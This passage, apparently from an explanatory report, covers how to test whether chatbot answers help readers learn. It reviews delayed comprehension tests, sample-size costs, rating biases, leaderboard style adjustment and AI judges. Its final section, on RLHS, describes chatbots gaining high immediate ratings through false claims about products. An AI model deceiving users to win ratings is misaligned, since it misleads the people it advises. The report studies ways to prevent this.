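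Readers take as long as they like over the answer, and the computer records the time. If A's readers learn more because A holds their attention longer, that is a real advantage of A. Some people will skip the reading, so the researcher should decide in advance how to identify them. The reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* counted a problem as skipped if a participant answered it within five seconds, since nobody could have read the passage that fast.

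The answer then disappears from the screen, and readers return for the test hours, days or weeks later. The test should begin with open questions, because closed questions can give away facts. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) first asked students to write down everything they remembered, then gave them questions that required inferences, followed by factual questions and finally multiple choice.

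People who do not know which answer each reader saw then score the written responses. Simple recall is easy to score consistently. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) divided each passage into 30 ideas and gave a point for each idea a student recalled. Two scorers marked 40 of the tests, and their totals correlated at 0.95.

Explanations leave more room for disagreement. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), two people scored 160 explanations of calculus problems on a four-level rubric. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.1's agreement with their consensus was 0.78, so an AI model could do much of the scoring while people check a sample. But an AI scorer might give extra credit for technical terms, which A's readers are more likely to use.

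### Questions about the medical test

A short test on the rare-disease example could contain these questions, in this order:

| Question | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the doctor think the positive result was probably a false alarm? | Healthy people greatly outnumber ill people, so a small error rate among them produces more positive results than the disease does. | Recall of the reasoning |
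| A test detects everyone with a certain disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone with a positive result to be ill? | Nobody can tell without knowing how common the disease is. | Noticing missing information |
| Another disease affects 1 person in 200. A test detects every case and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. What share of people with a positive result are ill? | About 20% | Transfer to new figures |
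| One bag in 500 contains a banned item. A scanner flags all of these bags and 3% of the others. How likely is a flagged bag to contain a banned item? | About 6% | Transfer to a new subject |
| Suppose doctors gave the test you read about only to patients with symptoms, 1 in 10 of whom have the disease. Would a positive result mean more, less or the same? | More. The chance of disease would be about 69% instead of 2%. | Transfer to a changed situation |
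| In the example you read, what share of people with a positive result had the disease? | About 2% | Recall of a fact |

A reader who remembers only A's conclusion can answer the last question and little else. The question with missing information comes early because later questions would remind readers that they need to know how common the condition is.

In their calculus experiment, Chen, Tang and their co-authors used similar problems, where the correct response was sometimes "Not enough information". On these problems, learners who had practised by writing explanations and getting AI feedback scored 11.9 percentage points higher for explanation quality than learners who had practised without explaining. Their multiple-choice answers were not significantly better, so a test without written explanations would have missed the difference.

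A question's wording can favour one answer even if the question's writer has seen neither. Percentages suit readers who learned A's formula, while counts such as "5 people in every 1,000" suit readers who learned B's method. The researcher could give each wording to half of each group and report the results separately. If B's readers do better only when the question already uses counts, they have learned a narrower skill than their total score suggests. The scoring key must also accept both "a low prior probability" and "very few people have it".

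### Why a delay matters

In their second experiment, Roediger and Karpicke had 180 students learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters over four periods. Some read the passage in every period, while others spent one or three of the periods writing down what they remembered, without feedback. The students then rated how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took the final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

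| How students spent the four periods | Times they read the passage | Expected memory (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only reread were the most confident and did best after five minutes, but they remembered the least a week later. A researcher who relied on their confidence or on the immediate test would have recommended the worst method for lasting memory. In the first experiment, with 120 students, the order had already reversed after two days. Students who had read the passage twice recalled 54% of it, while those who had read it once and practised recalling it recalled 68%.

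These students used different methods to study the same text, whereas readers of A and B read different texts. A similar reversal is plausible when one answer makes readers work something out, as B does, but the experiments did not test this. The experiments also measured memory for facts, and the order might differ on transfer questions.

Taking a test strengthens memory, so an immediate test affects the results of a later one. A researcher who wants results at both times can use different questions each time. In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026), ten university students took a test on one set of ten words after three days and on another set after seven. Using different questions works less well for an explanation, because answering one question about false alarms can help a reader answer the next. Randomly assigning each reader to either an early or a late test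 is safer.

### How long to wait

The best delay depends on when the user will need the knowledge. A patient with a positive result may see a doctor within days, so a test after two or three days would be realistic. A student may need an explanation in an exam several weeks later.

Kreijkes and colleagues chose a three-day delay to measure long-term memory before students had forgotten too much. If nearly everyone scores close to zero, a test cannot show which answer was better. Few people would remember much of a single chatbot answer after 45 days, but a delay that long can work when they have studied a subject for hours. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a presentation on a topic in AI, half of them with ChatGPT and half without. In a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and the others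 68.5%. The ChatGPT group had studied for only 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, but a smaller gap remained after Barcaui adjusted for study time.

A test in the same session is cheaper, and readers cannot drop out or look things up between sessions. It should follow a few minutes of unrelated work, such as arithmetic, so that readers cannot rely on sentences they have just read. Such a test is informative about comprehension, because someone who cannot solve a new problem ten minutes after reading an explanation will probably not solve it a week later. It is less useful for predicting which of two successful explanations readers will remember longer.

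A developer could therefore use immediate transfer questions for most comparisons and give a random share of readers the delayed test instead, to check whether the ranking holds. That share has to be large enough to detect a change. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a study of an AI tutoring system, found that scores immediately after the lesson had risen by 22.8 percentage points with the system and 15.7 with an ordinary chatbot. In the smaller group that took a later test, the gains were 18.9 and 14.7 points. The advantage may have shrunk, but the group was too small to tell.

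### What recent delayed tests found

Kreijkes and colleagues collected both opinions and delayed test scores in an experiment with 405 students aged 14 and 15 in seven English schools. Each student studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Every student used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 for one passage. For the other, some students only took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. The researchers did not tell the students that a test would follow.

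Three days later, students remembered and understood more of the passages on which they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than of those they had studied with the chatbot alone. But most preferred using the chatbot to taking notes and thought it had helped them more. A developer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the less effective way of studying. The study compared ways of studying rather than written answers, and the chatbot was already an old model when the results were published.

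Google's test of Learn Your Way, an experimental AI-augmented textbook, had a better result. The program rewrites a textbook chapter for a student's grade level and interests, adds quizzes, and offers the material in other formats, such as slides and an audio lesson. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 students aged 15 to 18 to study a chapter on the adolescent brain either with this program or with an ordinary PDF.

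Students with the program scored 77% on an immediate test, compared with 68% for the PDF readers. Three days later, the researchers emailed a shorter test, which 58 students completed within the four days allowed. The program's users scored 78% and the PDF readers 67%, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Students' opinions also favored the program, as the delayed scores did. In a survey straight after the first test, 97% of the program's users agreed that it had helped them gain a good understanding, compared with 87% of the PDF readers.

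The result is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction, and found p-values of about 0.03. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06. The program's users also studied for almost nine minutes longer on average. A statistical check found no sign that study time affected scores, but 60 students are too few to rule out an effect. All the users had also taken the program's quizzes, which may have helped them as recall tests helped Roediger and Karpicke's students. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (LearnLM Team, 2025), the first report on this trial, concedes that the study cannot show which component made the difference.

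Also surprisingly, scores hardly changed over several days. The PDF readers lost only one percentage point. The second test may have been easier, since it used fewer questions. Taking the immediate test may have strengthened the students' memories. They also took the second test unsupervised, so some may have looked up the answers.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used a delay of 24 to 36 hours to study how well people learn the rules that guide a robot. Participants watched a simulated robot taxi avoid some squares and seek out others, then predicted its route on new maps. During the lesson, one group only made predictions, a second also explained its predictions, and a third explained and corrected mistaken routes.

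Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for the later test. The two groups that had given explanations improved slightly between the tests and the other group got slightly worse, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Participants' ratings of how much each exercise had improved their understanding did not differ significantly either. In a pilot, Narayan noticed that people often rated an exercise as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If readers of AI answers do the same, they will undervalue answers that correct them.

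### How many readers it takes

The number of readers depends mainly on the size of the difference that the researcher wants to detect. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. For two equal groups, the number of readers per answer is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

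where $d$ is the difference in SD. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A reasonable target for $d$ is 0.24, the advantage in test scores that Asher and colleagues found for their Socratic tutor. The formula then gives 273 readers for each answer.

A pretest reduces this number because it explains part of the variation between readers. If pretest and final scores correlate at $r$, the researcher can multiply $n$ by $1-r^2$. With a correlation of 0.6, that factor is 0.64, so 175 readers per answer are enough. The table is based on paying each reader $4, which might cover 15 minutes over two sessions.

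| Difference to detect | Readers per answer, no pretest | Cost | Readers per answer, pretest correlating at 0.6 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 SD | 63 | $504 | 41 | $328 |
| 0.24 SD | 273 | $2,184 | 175 | $1,400 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | $12,560 | 1,005 | $8,040 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many readers. Google's trial, with 29 students in each group at the later test, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.74 standard deviations or more. *StudentBench* could not rank its AI tutors because it had too few students for each.

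These costs don't include writing the questions or scoring the responses, and they apply only if every reader returns. If a quarter of readers drop out, the researcher has to start with 364 per answer instead of 273. Laboratory studies are far more expensive. Google's participants received $115 to $160 each for a 90-minute session, travel and the follow-up test. At the lower rate, 546 readers would cost about $63,000.

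Preference comparisons are much cheaper than a delayed test. At the same $16 hourly rate, a seven-minute comparison costs about $1.87, so the $2,184 for one delayed test would buy about 1,170 comparisons.

The quality of the questions also matters, because guessing and other kinds of luck hide real differences between groups. A test's reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. Kreijkes and colleagues estimated it at 0.78 for their ten multiple-choice questions on the Cuba passage, but only 0.56 for the ten on South Africa. The number of readers a study needs is inversely proportional to reliability, so using the South Africa questions would require about 40% more readers.

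#### Having each reader study many topics

A researcher can save more by having each reader study several topics. Suppose a developer wants to compare two styles of explanation, a polished one like A and one like B that leaves a step to the reader. Each reader studies ten unrelated topics, five in each style, and a computer randomly assigns the topics to the styles. The researcher then compares each reader's scores in the two styles, as in Harvard's crossover experiment.

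If $k$ is the number of topics and $\rho$ is the correlation between a reader's scores on any two of them, the total number of readers is

$$N = \frac{4\,(1-\rho)}{k}\times\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

With ten topics and a correlation of 0.5, 28 readers are enough to detect an effect of 0.24 SD, compared with 546 when each person reads one answer. The saving in money is smaller because each reader works for longer. If $2 of the original $4 pays for joining the study and returning, and the other $2 pays for one topic, a reader of ten topics costs $22. The study then costs $616 instead of $2,184.

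This design measures the average effect of a style and gives little information about any single pair of answers. The average also depends on which topics the researcher chose. If the advantage of one style varies between topics by 0.2 SD, an average over ten topics has a margin of error of about 0.12 SD from the choice of topics alone. The researcher can reduce this error by adding topics but not by adding readers.

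The topics also have to be unrelated. Someone who learns B's counting method from an answer about a medical test can use it on a later problem about spam filters, even if the answer to that problem was in A's style. Some topics will have harder questions than others, but the random assignment balances this on average, and item response theory can adjust for the remaining differences.

### What can go wrong

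#### Readers who do not come back

Dropout that differs between groups is worse than a smaller sample because it biases the comparison. Suppose A and B are equally informative, but the weakest fifth of A's readers skip the delayed test while all of B's readers take it. A's average score will then be about 0.35 SD too high, which is more than the real difference the study was designed to detect.

| Study | Participants at the start | Delay | Participants at the end | Supervised final test |
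|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayan | 39 | 24–36 hours | 30 | No |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | 405 | 3 days | 344 (after exclusions) | Yes |
| Heldreth and colleagues | 60 | 3–7 days | 58 | No |
| Barcaui | 120 | 45 days | 85 | Yes |

In Barcaui's study, 35 students dropped out, almost equally from both groups. Fewer people dropped out of Narayan's study, but only 8 of the 13 participants who had explained their predictions returned, compared with 12 of the 14 who had not. The apparent improvement among those who explained may therefore reflect which of them came back.

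Online recruits can leave even during a single session. In the calculus experiment, which took almost two hours, 104 people who had passed the screening question dropped out and 92 finished. Researchers can reduce dropout by keeping sessions short and paying most of the fee at the end. They should also compare the pretest scores of the people who left each group, although this reveals only differences that the pretest measured.

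#### Readers who study in between

Some readers will look up the subject during the delay. A surprise test makes this less likely, and researchers can ask readers afterwards whether they looked it up. Kreijkes and colleagues did this and used the answers to decide whom to exclude from the analysis.

But an answer may deserve credit for making people curious enough to read more. If B prompts more of its readers to look up Bayes' theorem, excluding those who do leaves out part of B's benefit. The researcher should report results with and without these readers.

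#### Readers who ask a chatbot

A person taking an online test can paste the questions into a chatbot. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found signs of how much this can distort scores. They analysed a mathematics placement test that more than 400 American colleges use. Some students take it under supervision at a testing centre, and others take it alone. They compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and manipulate a graph on the screen.

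Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. If students originally solved 75% of the word problems, they would now solve about 69% in supervised tests and about 85% in unsupervised ones. Someone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were learning more.

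Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and four of the five work for the company that owns the test. The supervised result comes from 6,698 responses, and its margin of error runs from a 2% drop to a 44% drop. Still, general changes in students or teaching would not easily explain why supervised and unsupervised results moved in opposite directions. Students also became faster at word problems relative to graph problems, but only when unsupervised.

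In a comparison between A and B, cheating would mostly hide real differences. If 30% of readers in both groups copy correct answers from a chatbot, the gap between the groups shrinks by about 30%, and the researcher would need roughly twice as many readers to detect it. If B's readers find the test harder and cheat more often, their cheating could even make B look better than A.

Supervision is the most reliable way to prevent cheating, but it can cost more than the rest of the study. Paying people the same amount regardless of score removes one reason to cheat, but also gives them less reason to try. Graph problems are less effective at preventing cheating than they used to be, because newer AI models can read images and operate a web browser.

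#### Benefits that the test does not measure

A comprehension test measures only part of what a good answer can do. The patient with the positive result may want reassurance, or advice on what to ask the doctor. Persuading them to attend the follow-up appointment could matter more than teaching them to calculate the odds. Many of the English students valued the chatbot for making difficult passages more accessible, which might encourage them to keep reading on their own.

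The people who take the test also differ from the people who ask the questions. A patient worried about a diagnosis will probably read more carefully than someone paid $4 to take the test, and may reread the answer several times before the appointment. A plain answer that paid readers skim might teach the patient a great deal. Recruiting people who have just asked a chatbot a similar question would make the result more realistic, but finding 273 of them for each answer about a rare disease would be hard.

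## Changing what raters do before they rate

Delayed tests are too expensive for most of the answers a chatbot writes, so developers will probably keep collecting ratings. They can try to make the ratings more accurate by, for example, having raters explain the answer in their own words or wait a few minutes before rating it. They can also adjust the ratings statistically, or ask an expert or an AI model to judge instead.

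### Calibration and discrimination

A rater's judgment can improve in absolute accuracy, or *calibration*, which is how closely people's estimates of their learning match their test scores. It can also improve in relative accuracy, or *discrimination*, which is how well people distinguish material they learned well from material they learned less well.

Suppose a rater believes that answer A about the medical test taught them 80% of what they need to know and that B taught them 70%. On a quiz, they would score 40% after reading A and 60% after reading B. A warning about overconfidence leads them to lower both estimates by 25 points, to 55% and 45%. Their average estimate now equals their average score, but they still choose A, so the reward model is trained on the same preference as before.

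Only better discrimination between answers corrects a preference comparison, because the rater's estimate for A, the answer that only seems informative, has to fall further than their estimate for B, the answer that informs. Better calibration can still help users, since someone who realises they have not understood an answer can ask a follow-up question.

### Explaining the answer or taking a test first

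People who try to explain how a zipper works often discover that they can't. Raters might discover similar gaps in their understanding of an AI answer if they had to explain it before judging it.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tried this with explanations of an AI model's decisions. Participants imagined lending money through a website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, and colours showed which details had raised or lowered the estimate. After exploring the table, they rated how well they understood the model. They then wrote an explanation of 50 to 100 words, answered eight questions about what the model would predict, and saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding again after each step. Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 crowdworkers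 took part alone.

| Average rating of own understanding (1–7) | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After exploring the table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation made the supervised participants significantly less confident, but it had no significant effect on the crowdworkers, who are more like paid raters. The crowdworkers spent 6.7 minutes writing, and the supervised group spent 10.9. Answering the questions didn't lower confidence in either group, even though both averaged fewer than three correct answers out of eight. The crowdworkers' ratings fell only when they saw their results, and by then a developer could use the test scores instead of the ratings.

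All participants saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment shows that people can become less confident but doesn't show that they can tell a good explanation from a poor one. The method is also expensive. At $16 an hour, 6.7 minutes of writing costs about $1.79, almost as much as a seven-minute preference comparison.

In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) also measured what people had learned. They showed a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy to German university students training to teach in primary schools. In the first of two studies, 88 students then had 30 minutes to apply the video's main ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill. Another 96 students only watched the video.

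The task lowered students' average rating of their own understanding from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, while students who only watched the video averaged 3.59. Both groups got about half the questions right on a knowledge test, so the task made students more cautious without teaching them more. Part of the drop may come from the questionnaire, because some of its statements were about the video when students answered before the task, but about the task when they answered afterwards.

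Students' belief in their understanding correlated with their test scores at 0.36 after the task, compared with 0.21 among those who only watched. Both correlations were statistically significant, but in groups of this size the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In the second study, 66 students either applied the ideas to new cases or repeated what the video had explained. Applying the ideas lowered students' belief in their understanding more, but right after the tasks this belief did not significantly correlate with knowledge in either group.

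About a month later, the correlation was 0.50 among the 31 returning students who had done either task and 0.03 among the 17 who had only watched. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer suggest that people need time to form a realistic view of what they know. But so few students returned that the difference could also be due to chance.

As in the lecture experiments, these correlations compare students with one another, so they don't show whether anyone could tell which of two videos taught them more. At the same hourly rate, a 30-minute task would also cost $8 per rater, twice the $4 for a reader to take a delayed test.

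Explaining an answer could still help raters tell which one informs better if it exposed more gaps in their understanding after one answer than after another. A rater who followed Bayes' theorem in answer A may be unable to reproduce it, while a rater who worked out the fraction in answer B may easily describe the imaginary group of 1,000 people. Testing this would require two explanations of the same subject, and each of these projects used only one.

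#### Hiding the text and asking questions

A short quiz takes less time than an explanation. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026) used a quiz in an experiment on recommendations for leisure activities, such as a film or a concert. Each of 122 participants read four six-sentence explanations. Everyone who read about an activity in the same language saw the same sentences, but the order varied. One version ordered them based on what the reader had emphasised when writing about other offers.

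After participants finished reading, the text disappeared. They said whether they would accept the recommendation, answered two multiple-choice questions about the explanation, and only then rated how well they had understood it.

| Basis for the order of sentences | Correct answers | Agreed that they had understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own earlier writing | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
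| Reader's own earlier writing, with a language model choosing the order | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |
| Another participant's writing | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average of the other participants | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

The versions that produced the most correct answers also received the highest ratings for understanding, although participants never learned whether their answers were right. Willingness to accept the recommendation did not correspond to the test scores, so a developer who asked only about acceptance would have missed the best version.

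This result is encouraging for the format, but everyone answered the questions before rating their understanding. Without a group that rated first, the experiment can't show that the questions made the ratings more accurate. The question about acceptance was also more about the activity than the explanation, since someone can understand a concert recommendation and still not want to go.

Research on practice tests suggests caution about quizzing raters before they rate. *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003) cites studies in which practice tests improved calibration. But Maki and Serra found that practice tests improved discrimination between texts only modestly, and only if the practice questions were identical to those on the final test. A project that has already written the final questions can use them to score the answers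 directly, so ratings are useful mainly for qualities the questions don't cover.

### Waiting before judging

A short delay can greatly improve people's predictions of what they will remember. Nelson and Dunlosky had people study pairs of words and judge how well they would remember each pair, either immediately or after studying other pairs. According to *I remember it now, so I’ll remember it later*, the immediate judgments correlated with later recall at 0.38 and the delayed ones at 0.9. This means that people put two word pairs in the right order 69% of the time when they judged immediately and 95% of the time after a delay. A meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber found a substantial benefit whatever the length of the delay, usually one to ten minutes.

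The delay works because it changes what people base their judgment on. Immediately after studying "dog–spoon", a person still has "spoon" in working memory, which briefly holds information in use. They retrieve the word easily, which makes the material feel better learned than it is, according to *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*. A few minutes later, they have to retrieve the word from long-term memory, as they will on the test. In *When Memory and Metamemory Align*, Hughes and Thomas (2022) likewise describe cues from long-term memory as generally the best guide to later recall.

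The benefit of waiting depends on hiding the answer. Someone who has studied the pair "dog–spoon" has to recall "spoon" only if they are shown "dog" alone. For the same reason, a rater who waits ten minutes and then compares two AI answers on the screen doesn't have to recall anything. The developer should show only the user's question and ask the rater to judge the answers from memory.

#### Delayed keywords and summaries

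Understanding a text is harder to check than remembering a word, so Thiede, Anderson and Therriault gave readers a task to help them check their understanding. They had 66 students read six encyclopedia texts of about 1,100 to 1,600 words on different subjects. One group read all six and then wrote five keywords that captured the essence of each, which for a text about the *Titanic* might include "iceberg" and "shipwreck". A second group wrote the keywords immediately after reading each text, and a third wrote none. All the students then rated how well they had understood each text and took a test on it.

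The students who wrote keywords after a delay gave ratings that matched their test scores significantly better than the other groups' ratings did. The students then chose which texts to reread. The table shows their test scores on the texts they chose and on the ones they left out.

| When students wrote keywords | First score on texts they chose to reread | First score on the other texts |
|---|---|---|
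| After reading all six texts | 27% | 78% |
| Immediately after each text | 43% | 49% |
| Never | 44% | 55% |

Students who wrote delayed keywords mostly chose to reread the texts they had understood badly. The others barely distinguished between texts they had understood and texts they hadn't. The three groups had done about equally well on the first test overall, so the delayed keywords had improved students' judgment, not their comprehension. Rereading the right texts then helped them learn. On new questions, the delayed-keyword group scored 66%, compared with 51% for those who wrote immediate keywords and 55% for those who wrote none.

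Waiting before listing a text's keywords helps people tell which texts they understood, an ability raters need when comparing two answers. Thiede and colleagues explain that fragments of a text remain active in the mind just after reading, so people can list keywords even for a text they did not understand. Once those fragments fade, people have much less to write about a text they didn't understand than about one they did.

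Later experiments support the idea that timing matters. *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy* (Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues, 2005) varied several delays separately and found that only the one between reading and writing made a difference, and that some delayed tasks did not help. *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (Anderson and Thiede, 2008) found in an experiment with 87 students that summaries helped only when students wrote them after a delay. The results suggest that delayed summaries lead people to judge a text by how well they remember its gist, while immediate summaries lead them to rely on details.

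#### Using the delay with AI answers

A rater could read one answer to each of six unrelated questions. Then, seeing only the questions, they could write five keywords for each answer and rate how well they had understood it. Writing five keywords should take much less time than writing an explanation, and reading the other answers creates a delay before the keyword task without making the rater wait.

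However, the method doesn't fit an ordinary preference comparison. The keyword experiments used texts on different subjects, whereas A and B are about the same one. A rater who reads both will remember one combined explanation of why the positive result is probably a false alarm, and may not know which answer it came from. Each rater should therefore read only one answer, chosen at random, and the developer should compare the two groups' average ratings.

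That comparison needs many raters. If ratings correlate with learning at $r$, and the style of an answer affects them only through learning, then a difference of $d$ in learning produces a difference of only $rd$ in the ratings. The number of raters needed is

$$n_{\text{ratings}} = \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{r^2}$$

A test needs 273 readers per answer to detect a difference of 0.24 SD. Ratings would need about 3,030 if their correlation with test scores were 0.3, and about 760 if it were 0.6. Doubling the correlation therefore cuts the number of raters needed by three quarters, but even at 0.6, ratings are cheaper only if each one costs less than 36% as much as a test. A rating could cost that little because the developer doesn't have to write questions on every topic or score the responses.

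The calculation also assumes that nothing else about an answer sways the ratings. If A's headings raise its ratings even after a delay, collecting more ratings will only measure that error more precisely. But delay might reduce the influence of appearance. Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which attractive design strongly affected people's first impressions of a product but mattered much less once they had used it for a while.

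### Adjusting ratings for length and style

Developers can also leave the rating task as it is and adjust the results. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, have published rankings that adjust for the length and formatting of answers. The calculation adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\theta_A-\theta_B)+\beta(x_A-x_B)]}}$$

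Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the models that wrote the two answers, $x_A$ and $x_B$ are their lengths, and $\beta$ is the effect of length on votes. A regression estimates the strengths and $\beta$ together from thousands of votes. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their own answers are longer than usual, the regression attributes that advantage to length. Similar terms can adjust for headings, lists and bold type.

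Suppose one model wins 73% of its comparisons with another, which corresponds to a total advantage of 1 in the exponent. If 0.6 of that advantage comes from its answers being longer, the remaining advantage is 0.4, and the formula predicts that it would win 60% of comparisons between equally long answers. The adjustment takes little extra work because the leaderboard already has the votes and the texts.

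$\beta$ includes every reason people vote for longer answers. Perhaps 0.4 of the 0.6 comes from padding and 0.2 from worked examples that help readers. The regression removes both effects, but a fair adjustment would remove only the effect of padding and leave the model with 65% of the wins. Votes alone can't separate the two reasons, because people choose the longer answer either way. The adjustment can also be too lenient. If padding makes readers learn less, the adjustment removes the votes padding gained but doesn't penalize the lost learning.

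Formatting presents the same problem. Headings may help people learn when they show how the parts of an explanation fit together, but they deserve no credit for only looking impressive. In Munduku's experiment, changing only the order of the sentences raised the share of correct answers from about 64% to 87%. Chatbot leaderboards do not usually adjust for sentence order, but lists and headings also organise information and could have similar benefits.

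Even with a perfect adjustment for style, the result would still measure what raters prefer. If A and B were equally long and had the same formatting, raters might still prefer A because it does the calculation for them. The regression would include that preference in its estimate of the model's strength.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend separating style from substance during rating. To assess accuracy, they suggest dividing an answer into individual facts, so that fluent writing influences the judgment less. This should help raters find errors, but it would not help them choose between A and B, which contain only correct statements.

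A developer could improve the adjustment for length and layout by testing how much readers learn from versions of the same answer that differ in those features. The developer could then remove only the votes that a feature's benefits to readers don't justify. The tests would have to cover different kinds of questions, because a list may help someone follow a recipe but not understand Bayes' theorem.

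### Replacing the rater

An expert or an AI judge doesn't have to rely on the feeling of having just learned something. But researchers need to compare these judgments with what readers learned or accomplished, and the comparisons so far are not very encouraging. The *StudentBench* tutors' results were too similar to show whether the experts had ranked them well, and GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at picking the more helpful plan in *Planorama*.

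Researchers more often check AI judges against human ratings. *XAI-ARENA* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of other AI models' predictions. It rated them on eight qualities, such as clarity and usefulness for making a decision, while playing four roles, including a data scientist and an end user with no technical background. 48 people also rated some of the same explanations. The rank correlation between the average human and AI ratings was 0.69 across 32 pairs, one for each of the eight qualities in four explanations.

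That figure may overstate how well the judge can identify the best explanation. People and the judge might agree, for example, that all four explanations are clearer than they are useful, which would raise the correlation even if they disagreed about which was most useful. When Fleischhauer and colleagues looked at each quality separately, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for usefulness in making a decision. With only four explanations, two random rankings would match perfectly one time in 24, so the separate figures are also unreliable.

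The people in this study took no comprehension test, so the judge may share their mistakes. Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using the judge to screen large numbers of explanations and find those that need a study with people, not to replace such studies.

#### Simulated readers

A developer could have an AI model play a beginner, read an answer and take the comprehension test, instead of asking the model for its opinion of the answer. If the simulated scores matched those of real readers, the developer could test thousands of answers at little cost.

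One obstacle is that a capable model can already use Bayes' theorem. To play a beginner, it has to predict which questions a beginner would get wrong, so its test score is another judgment about the answer. In the study by Fleischhauer and colleagues, the judge generally gave lower ratings as an end user than as a data scientist. The role therefore changed its ratings, but this doesn't show that it rated as a real end user would. A weaker model might genuinely be unable to solve the problem beforehand, but it could fail for different reasons than a person would.

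Forgetting is even harder to simulate. If the answer stays in the model's input during the test, the model can consult it, and if the developer removes the answer, the model has no access to it at all. A person tested a week later usually remembers part of the answer, and what they remember depends partly on how they read it. The Planorama agent's results predicted which plan would be more helpful to people on 63% of trivia questions, but the agent didn't need to simulate forgetting because people also had the plan in front of them. Its success is therefore evidence about simulating how people perform with a plan rather than what they learn from it.

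A developer could check a simulated reader using pairs of answers that real readers have already studied for a delayed test. The check would count how often the simulation scores the answer that taught people more higher than the other. Some pairs should include a more polished answer that taught less, because otherwise a simulation that scores answers on polish alone could pass.

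## Training on outcomes instead of impressions

A rater who waits before judging an answer still reports an impression of it. A developer can instead reward a chatbot for what happens after people use its answers, such as whether a customer buys a suitable product or a student solves the next problem.

### Judging advice after the outcome

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to predict how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the benefit they expect the *foresight value* of the advice. The *hindsight value* is the benefit it brings given how things really are. In simplified notation,

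$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{advice}}}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}[U(s)]$$

Here $U$ is the benefit to the user, and $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer needs. The first average, the foresight value, uses $b_{\text{advice}}$, the user's beliefs after reading the advice. The second uses $W$, a description of the world that does not depend on the advice. Good advice can raise both values by leading to a better choice. A false claim about the television raises only the foresight value, so training on immediate ratings rewards such claims.

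Real outcomes take time to observe, and bad advice could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. After each conversation, a simulated customer makes a decision, a *world model* predicts the result, and an evaluator rates the advice in light of that prediction. The prediction may be wrong, but it is based on the product details rather than the conversation, so the chatbot cannot raise its score by making a bad purchase sound successful.

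The researchers also prove that the error from stopping the simulation early shrinks exponentially as the simulated period gets longer. The proof assumes that later benefits count for steadily less, which is a more reasonable assumption for a purchase than for an education.

#### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers on what to buy in an online shop, where to eat and which online course to take. In each conversation, the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, but the customer had to ask for them.

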